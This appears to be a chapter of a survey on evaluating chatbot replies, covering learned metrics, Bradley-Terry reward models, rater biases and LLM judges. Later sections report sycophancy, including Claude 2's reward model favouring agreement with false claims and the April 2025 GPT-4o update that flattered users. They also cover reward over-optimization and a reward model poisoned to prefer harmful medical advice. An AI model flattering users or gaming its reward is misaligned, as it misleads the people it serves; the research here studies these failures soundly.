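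The less information a metric has about a reply, the closer its safest prediction is to the average score for all replies. Shrinking every score toward the average by the same proportion would not change the ranking, but scores for unusual replies shrink more. A direct reply like A resembles many rated examples, so the metric can learn to score it highly. Few rated replies resemble B, so B gets a middling score even if it is excellent, and a strange but useless reply gets a middling score too. Unusual replies therefore rank below familiar good ones, regardless of how raters would have scored them.

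In one example from Lowe and colleagues, a user asks whether they are "out of twitter jail yet". The human rater gave the playful reply "did you tweet too much?" a 5, and ADEM gave it 3.2. ADEM's highest score among the twelve replies they printed was 3.4, for "i'm not sure. i just don't know what to do with it", which the rater gave a 3.

Sai and colleagues argue for another explanation, that ADEM's formula makes scores similar because multiplying vectors together pushes the vectors for different replies into a narrow bundle. They did find the vectors bundled, with an average cosine similarity to the mean vector of 0.59 across 200,000 replies. But Lowe and colleagues had fixed the network that produces the vectors before fitting the formula to any ratings, so the formula can't have caused the bundling. Squared error seems the likelier main cause of the similar scores, though similar vectors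 would make it harder to tell replies apart. Sai and colleagues make a related, stronger point that ADEM's score is linear for a given conversation and reference, so a reply whose vector lies halfway between those of two good replies gets a score halfway between theirs, even if it is nonsense.

### Scoring without a reference or ratings

By 2020, researchers had larger pretrained language models, and many tried to avoid both reference replies and expensive human ratings. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model, on two tasks that need only ordinary conversations as training data.

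1. Predict a hidden word. USR hides each word of a reply in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the missing words. Garbled replies do badly.
2. Tell the true next reply from a random one. The probability that the reply is the true one serves as a score for relevance and interest. A generic reply such as "I see" turns up in both groups, so it should get about 0.5.

The second task makes USR good at detecting replies from other conversations. It could still miss D, because a random reply would rarely mention both tasks and waiting.

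Mehri and Eskenazi did use human ratings to combine these scores. Dialogue researchers rated replies for five qualities, such as naturalness, and for overall quality. Mehri and Eskenazi then used a regression to estimate how much each quality contributed to the overall rating. The weights differed between annotators. One cared most about naturalness, while another cared more about whether the reply used a fact the chatbot had been given.

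USR's rank correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.42 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about interesting facts, compared with 0.34 for METEOR, the best overlap metric. On PersonaChat, where speakers play assigned characters, USR reached 0.47 and METEOR 0.25. The true-or-random classifier alone reached 0.48 on PersonaChat, so the fitted weights did not improve the correlation there.

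FED, from Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, needs no further training at all. DialoGPT is a chatbot that learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges. FED puts it in the user's place and computes how likely it is to answer a reply with each of several stock remarks. For interest, the positive remarks $p_i$ include "Wow! Very interesting" and the negative ones $n_j$ include "That's really boring":

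$$\text{FED}=\sum_i \log P(p_i\mid c,r)-\sum_j \log P(n_j\mid c,r)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation and $r$ is the reply being scored. The designers wrote the remarks and adjusted them slightly on ten conversations, so FED is partly a hand-built score. Its best version correlated at 0.21 with overall ratings of single replies and at 0.44 with ratings of whole conversations. For single replies, the correlation was 0.41 on interest but only 0.15 on relevance. Mehri and Eskenazi point out that people tell each other when something is interesting but hardly ever remark that a reply was relevant, so DialoGPT had few such remarks to learn from.

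### Different winners on different datasets

Most of these metrics had been tested only on their developers' own data. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on 10 datasets with human ratings. The table gives rank correlations with those ratings for single replies on the six datasets that include reference replies. GRADE tracks how topics change during a conversation, and DEB was trained on human-written replies, including irrelevant ones written to pass as relevant.

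| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
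| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Average of all metrics | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

ADEM's correlation with human ratings was close to zero on every dataset except Twitter, the source of its training data, and even there METEOR did much better. Five different metrics ranked first across the six datasets, including USL-H on PersonaChat. USR ranked first on Topical-Chat but had almost no correlation with ratings on DailyDialog. DynaEval, which models how the turns of a conversation depend on each other, had the highest correlation with ratings of whole conversations in the FED dataset, at 0.55, but scored −0.02 on Topical-Chat.

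Some of this is because metrics were tested on ratings their own developers had collected. USR's developers collected the ratings for the first two datasets, and GRADE's developers collected those for the next three. The results also depend on which chatbots were rated. The Twitter replies came from fairly simple systems, whose worst replies are often so far off that counting words is enough to catch them. On that dataset, the top four metrics all compare a reply with a reference and were not trained on dialogue.

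In a research contest held soon afterwards, one team's results fell even more sharply. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, barred entrants from training directly on human quality scores, because metrics trained this way easily overfit, learning the peculiarities of their training data. Entrants could still tune their metrics on 14 public datasets. One team had the best result on 11 of these, with an average correlation of 0.52 across the public datasets, but averaged only 0.02 on five hidden datasets, probably because of excessive tuning. The three best entries on the hidden data averaged between 0.28 and 0.30, and all three combined several metrics using weights learned from data.

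### Learning from ratings again

Two projects from 2025 returned to human ratings, with better language models and different aims. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefBERT, which is close to ADEM in design. A small, 150-million-parameter language model reads the reference and the candidate as one text and predicts a rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it with squared error on about 19,000 rated answers from two collections, Prometheus and MOCHA. They call these human ratings but don't say who gave the Prometheus ones. PrefBERT doesn't see the user's message, so its scores for B and C would again depend on how much they resemble the reference.

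Li and colleagues built PrefBERT as a training reward and never measured its correlation with people directly. Instead, they trained copies of a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards and compared the results. The training method generates a group of replies to each prompt and turns each reply's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ spreads out scores that are close together, so the tendency of scores to cluster near the middle matters less here than it did for ADEM, but it also amplifies any noise in the scores.

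| Reward used in training | Average GPT-4 rating | Average human rating | Rated 4 or 5 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51% |

The evidence supports PrefBERT as a better reward than word overlap, but not a precise figure for the improvement. The gap was large in GPT-4's ratings but small in people's. The human averages also can't all be right, because PrefBERT's chatbot averaged 3.5 or more on each of the three sets of prompts but 3.36 overall. The human raters were four of the paper's own authors. They didn't see the chatbots' names, but formatting could have helped them tell the chatbots apart, since 81% of the PrefBERT chatbot's replies used headings, lists or similar formatting, compared with 22% for ROUGE-L's.

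AutoMetrics (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer ratings because it learns only how to combine existing evaluators.

1. A language model looks at the task and some rated examples and writes 17 new evaluators, most of them LLM judges with one criterion or a rubric each.
2. A search picks the 30 most suitable candidates from these and a bank of 48 published metrics.
3. A regression weights the candidates by how well they predict the human ratings, keeps the best five, and fits the weights again.

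The regression is partial least squares. With $X$ as the table of standardized scores and $y$ as the ratings, it chooses the weights $w$ by

$$w^*=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\operatorname{cov}(Xw,y)^2$$

In this simple form, each metric's weight is proportional to its covariance with the ratings. This works better than ordinary regression when there are many overlapping metrics and few ratings.

With Qwen3-32B as the language model, AutoMetrics had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with ratings of chatbot helpfulness. This is a negligible gain over a plain LLM judge and the best published metric, which both got 0.33. For product descriptions, which no metric in the bank was made for, AutoMetrics got 0.38 and the plain judge got 0.27. That is a 40% improvement (the paper's headline figure is 33.4%), but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

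Ryan and colleagues also ran a check like the ADEM audit, using a language model to make good outputs worse. AutoMetrics gave the worsened outputs lower scores in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task, whereas ADEM gave lower scores to only about half of the reversed replies.

### When fitted weights beat chosen ones

The closest comparison in *AutoMetrics* is with DnA-Eval, in which a language model picks three criteria and their weights without seeing any ratings. With the same Qwen model, AutoMetrics scored 0.34 for chatbot helpfulness, compared with 0.26 for DnA-Eval, and 0.38 for product descriptions, compared with 0.23. The two methods differ in their criteria as well as their weights, so fitting to human ratings may not explain the whole difference.

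Fitting a combination of metrics to human ratings helps most when no single metric already suits the task. On development data for product descriptions, the best single metric had a correlation of 0.35, and a fitted combination of five had 0.47. For chatbot helpfulness, both had a correlation of 0.39. The weights that Subasic and colleagues fitted also helped more with style than with content.

A metric trained on human ratings also needs enough of them. AutoMetrics stopped improving at about 80 ratings, and below that Ryan and colleagues leave out the published metrics, since some will match a few ratings by chance. MetaMetrics, an earlier method that fits a more flexible model, had a correlation of −0.21 on product descriptions after training on 57 examples. With so few ratings, weighting the metrics equally is safer. The plain average of all the metrics in Yeh and colleagues' study involved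 no fitting, yet beat every individual metric on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. It did poorly on DailyDialog, where most of the metrics it averaged were weak.

The ratings should come from the same kind of conversation, and preferably the same chatbots, that the metric will score. Ryan and colleagues found that even changing the language model behind the judges made the fitted metrics less accurate, so they recommend refitting the metrics whenever that model changes.

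## What does a reward model learn from human choices?

Ratings like those behind ADEM depend on how each person uses the scale, since one rater may give a 4 to a reply that another would give a 3. Asking people which of two replies is better avoids that problem. But training a chatbot requires a score for each reply, so developers have to turn the choices into scores. Most scalar reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

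### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives every reply a hidden score $r$ and assumes that people choose a reply with a probability proportional to $e^r$. For two replies to the same message:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_1}$ gives the second. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 means little by itself.

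Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimizing the negative log of the probability of the actual choice, as *RewardBench 2* sets out:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})=\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. It is therefore highest when the model scores the rejected reply well above the chosen one.

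A reward model is usually a language model in which a single vector $w$ replaces the part that picks the next word (Puri and Prakash, 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*). The score is $r=w^{\top}h$, where $h$ is the model's internal vector at the end of the reply, so information about the conversation can affect the score only through this product.

Now suppose 100 people compare two replies to the deadline message, and 70 choose A ("Ask your boss which tasks can wait") over B ("Pack for it like a short trip"). With $d=r_A-r_B$, the average loss is

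$$\mathcal{L}(d)=-0.7\log\sigma(d)-0.3\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(d)=0.7$, which gives $d=\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. Real datasets often have only one vote per pair, so a reward model has to estimate such gaps from many similar pairs.

The formula also predicts choices that nobody made. If B beats a third reply by 70 to 30 as well, the gaps add up to 1.69, and the model predicts that A would beat the third reply by about 84 to 16, though people's actual choices may not be that consistent.

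### What a 70 to 30 split leaves out

A gap of 0.85 could come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A, or from 70 who always want direct advice and 30 who always want the metaphor. In the second case, a chatbot could please nearly everyone by learning who likes what, but the score doesn't show that there are two groups. A chatbot that maximizes the score will give A every time, so those 30 people will always get the reply they like less.

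The score also counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. The 70 may barely mind which reply they get, while the 30 find reply A cold. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result that Bradley-Terry training on such mixed data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat others.

Raters often split like this. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compare the same two replies. In 45.6% of pairs, raters took opposite sides on which reply was better overall. In HelpSteer2, where people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, 24% of replies received both low and high ratings. Raters agreed much more about harmlessness, with full agreement in 87% of MultiPref cases.

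Wang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that produces a spread of scores. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a score remains, then repeats this 32 times. On HelpSteer2, the scores fell into separate clusters for 63% of the replies that had polarized the human raters and 38% of those on which raters differed by at most a point, so the clusters are a rough guide to disagreement. The spread was most useful for identifying pairs the model should skip. On one test of helpfulness, the model picked the preferred reply in 80.8% of all pairs, and in 88.1% of the rest when it skipped the 30% it was least sure about. Using the spread to rank every reply gained less than half a point.

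### Confident and long replies

People's choices also reflect things other than quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check 900 texts, mostly from language models, for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and needless refusals. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in restating what the user had supplied, lowered it much less.

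One explanation is that raters missed the factual errors. To test this, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 replies, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Style of reply | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
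|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers wrongly judged the cautious replies to be less accurate than the assertive ones. They found three times as many errors in the cautious replies, while the researchers found half as many in the cautious replies as in the assertive ones. The researchers' exact error rates are uncertain because they rest on at most about 60 replies per style and the researchers knew what they were looking for. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, which left less room for error. Neither these limits nor the difference in length explains why crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive replies.

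Raters also tended to give higher overall quality ratings to replies that a separate group judged more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), and they rated the cautious replies lowest of all. This doesn't prove that tone caused the high ratings, since good replies may simply sound more confident, but a reward model would learn the connection either way.

Length has a similar effect. In the first set of texts, ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Developers can try to remove this effect by adding the lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

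$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r_1-r_2+\lambda(\ell_1-\ell_2)\big)$$

During training, λ captures the general preference for longer replies. The developers then drop the λ term and use $r$ alone. This works best if length and quality are unrelated. If longer replies in the data really are more complete, λ also captures some of the preference for completeness. The method corrects only for length, and correcting for a confident tone would need a separate measure.

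RM-Bench, a test from 2024, measures how well reward models recognize the correct reply regardless of presentation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the test pairs sound replies with ones containing deliberate errors and varies how polished each looks. In the hard version, the wrong reply is more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results for a range of reward models. Six earlier models scored between 42% and 63% on the hard version, where guessing gets 50%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 89% when presentation favored the right answer and 42% when it favored the wrong one. The best newer model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, was trained on 40 million preference pairs and scored 93.5% on the hard version. The smallest model in that series scored only 55%.

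That is a large improvement without any change in the basic design. But RM-Bench has a right answer for each question, so a reward model could do well on it and still favor the longer of two sound replies. Raters also tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, which puts creative replies like B at a disadvantage.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression to predict from these features which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no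 single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The reward model scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The test was severe because the agreeing replies were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

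Agreeing with users is often right, but the 2023 regression did not separate sound beliefs from false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in three datasets. An LLM judge assessed the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of the 299 examples checked. The gap below is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

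| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement seems to be a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The Chatbot Arena data is more worrying because its voters, who judge replies to their own messages, rewarded agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. They may not want to hear the other side of a quarrel they have just described.

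Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries, chose among four replies. The small gap in this dataset suggests that the way developers collect choices can reduce the problem, but the dataset differs from the others in too many ways to attribute the small gap to any one difference.

### How much better raters would help

Hosking and colleagues suggest using selected, trained and well-motivated raters. The difference between their own error counts and the crowdworkers' shows how much this could help. Better instructions alone may not be enough, because the crowdworkers had already been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Checking takes time, and the study paid £0.60 per pair.

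Quality control usually means dropping raters who disagree too much with the rest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, so they agree with one another and pass the check. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment agreed reasonably well on factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale), but crowdworkers in the second experiment still missed most of them. Choices also depend on who the raters are, since even careful people have different values.

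### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known case of sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

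OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

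A modest change in the weights of a sum can reverse a ranking in this way. Suppose the main signal puts an honest reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the thumbs signal puts the flattering reply 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.4, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. OpenAI has not published its weights or a test of the thumbs signal alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

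The checks before release came out as follows:

- The offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who try out each new model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy.

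OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The company could hardly have found the problem through its A/B tests, because they measured much the same approval that the thumbs signal had rewarded in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces the company's first statement, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

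OpenAI first changed the chatbot's standing instructions, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned an optional trial phase for users.

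### What users reveal without choosing

A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, but it is weaker evidence than a preference pair. Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so the topic and the user's mood can't favor either one, whereas a thumbs-down may only mean that the user had a bad day. Other signals, such as whether the user writes back, at what length, and how cheerfully, involve no deliberate judgement.

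Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several of these signals on 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had given to the public. For each signal, they trained a classifier on the conversation and a reply to predict whether the user's next message would show it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the picks with BlenderBot's normal replies, and GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behavior. The lead is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

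| What the classifier predicted | Lead over normal replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user writes back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user writes 5 words or more, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Optimizing for any answer at all brought no improvement and made replies more provocative, perhaps because people respond when something annoys them. Optimizing for joy as well halved the share of controversial replies. The percentages seem to be based on about 200 replies per version, so the rise to 24.5% could be chance, but the fall to 8.5% is less likely to be.

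Most of the signals also made BlenderBot ask more questions, raising the share of replies that sought information from 32.5% to as much as 60%. For the deadline message, such a classifier would probably give C, "Is this the third time this month?", a high score because it invites an answer. That would be right if the question helps the user, but the classifier would give it a high score even if it didn't.

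### When a higher score means a worse reply

A reward model's score reflects partly real quality and partly error. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N replies and the one with the highest score is kept. When N is small, most of the replies are ordinary ones, which the reward model scores fairly accurately. A larger N includes more unusual replies, some of which the reward model scores far too high, and those get the highest scores. Training the chatbot on the score has the same effect. Researchers call this over-optimization.

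Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed this curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

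Here $d$ measures how far the replies have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more preference data allowed more optimization before the decline. The experiment shows how a learned score diverges from the standard it learned from, but no person rated the replies.

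Reward models from 2024 and 2025 still show signs of this. Wang and colleagues used several of them to pick the best of up to 32 answers to factual, math and coding questions. For some, accuracy levelled off or fell as the number of answers grew. Their own model kept improving up to 32 answers, but picking from so few is a much weaker test than full training.

Optimization can also turn a slight bias into a strong habit. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from the chatbot's original behavior. If every agreeable reply scores $g$ points more than every other reply, the ideal result of training is

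$$\text{odds of agreeing after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{g/\tau}$$

Suppose a chatbot goes along with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeable reply by only 55 to 45. Then $g$ is 0.20, and with $\tau=0.1$ the odds of agreeing rise more than sevenfold, so the chatbot agrees 65% of the time. If raters prefer the other reply by 55 to 45, it agrees only 3% of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal but shifts the rate in the same direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the general case, in which agreement grows if the original chatbot's agreeable replies tend to earn higher rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses that the direction therefore depends on the bias in the data, and that training on human feedback does not always increase sycophancy.

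Sharma and colleagues found that as Claude 2's training went on, it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made a related chatbot repeat fewer mistakes. In a harder test, they told that chatbot to be sycophantic and used the reward model to choose from 4,096 replies. For the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one. Including a request for truthful answers in the conversation given to the reward model reduced the problem somewhat and took almost no extra work.

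### How accurate are current reward models?

*RewardBench 2* gives a reward model four replies to each of 1,865 messages. In five of its six areas only one reply is right, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, and the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. For full marks, the gap between right and wrong answers must also exceed the gaps among the right answers. If A, B and C all count as good replies to the deadline message and D is nonsense, scores of 3, 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give the right order but fail the second condition, because C and D are closer together than A and B.

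These are the mid-2025 results for the best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge:

| Area | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Human preferences are harder to predict than these labels, most of which are based on facts or fixed rules. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced a test based on people's choices between two replies. When Wang and colleagues compared more than 20 reward models and judges, another model in the Skywork series scored highest on this test, at 70.6%, and most scored between 60% and 68%. The highest achievable score is probably well below 100%, since Wang and colleagues put agreement between human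 annotators on HH-RLHF at only about 63%.

Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. The scores predicted the results of full training less well, since reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built on a different base model from the chatbot they were training.

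The score can also stay high after a reward model has learned to prefer harmful advice. Puri and Prakash trained the same Skywork model on 1,000 extra pairs that labelled harmful medical advice as the better reply. Before this training, the model preferred sound advice in all 799 test pairs, which covered eight subjects, including law and careers. Afterwards it preferred the harmful advice in 88% of them, yet its *RewardBench 2* average fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. In a control, both replies in each training pair gave sound medical advice, and the politer one was labelled as better. This training also led the model to prefer harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, so a little training on tone can make a reward model worse at judging content.

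Generative reward models are meant to help with content, because they can work through a reply before judging it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) presents one that judges each reply against a rubric for the task and can use tools to check it. It scored 55.0 on the precise-instruction part of *RewardBench 2*, while the next best generative model in the comparison scored 41.9. Skywork had scored 66.3 the year before, though the test conditions may differ. On ordinary chat in the original RewardBench, the new model scored 85.4, well below larger generative models, which scored 95.3. So far, writing out the reasoning has not given generative models a general lead over a scalar model with very good data.

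Rubrics can also reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. The trained model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric should check how the judge scores replies to users who are wrong.

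## How far do LLM judges agree with people?

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, so a developer can have one running within an hour. This setup doesn't train the judge to match human choices. Any agreement with people comes from what the language model has already learned, and developers have to measure that agreement.

### From prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes judging prompts that later studies have reused. The prompt for comparing two replies instructs the model to be impartial and to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, and tells the model to ignore the order of the replies, their length and the assistants' names. The user's message and the two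 replies come next. The model writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict as A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets, so that a program can find it.

That list is a loose rubric because it doesn't assign weights to the qualities. For the deadline message, the prompt doesn't specify whether B ("Pack for it like a short trip") should gain points for creativity or lose them for lack of detail. C ("Is this the third time this month?") is at a disadvantage because the prompt favors replies that answer the question. A developer who values replies like C has to add that to the rubric.

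To rate a single reply, a judge can simply write a number. Another method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible rating before it writes anything, as Narayanan (2026) does in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*:

$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,P(k)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the score is the weighted average of the ratings, 3.8. This can separate two replies that would both get a 4, but many commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities.

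Running every comparison in both orders, as Han and Kim did, takes twice as many judgments. Picking the order at random avoids the extra judgments and cancels the effect of order on average over many comparisons, but order still affects each verdict.

A reference answer helps an LLM judge when the question has a right answer. GPT-4, the strongest judge in 2023, accepted wrong solutions to math problems in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes even when it could solve the problem itself. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

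### The origin of the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues are also the source of the common claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in areas such as writing, role play and math, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. These are the results for the opening questions:

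| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

The first column excludes every comparison that either judge called a tie. GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie if it changed when the order of the replies was swapped. These exclusions remove 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, probably including many of the hardest. With ties included, the 66% agreement between GPT-4 and a person corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and the 63% agreement between two people to about 0.45.

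GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. A judge can do this by consistently siding with the majority. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B for the deadline message. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time.

The 85% also depends on which chatbots were compared. They ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model without any chat training. When Zheng and colleagues looked at each pair separately, agreement rose from about 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most lopsided. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

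### Twenty-one newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test in March and April 2026. They had 21 models from nine providers make about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people labelled A, B or tie.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs in which one reply is objectively correct.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply.

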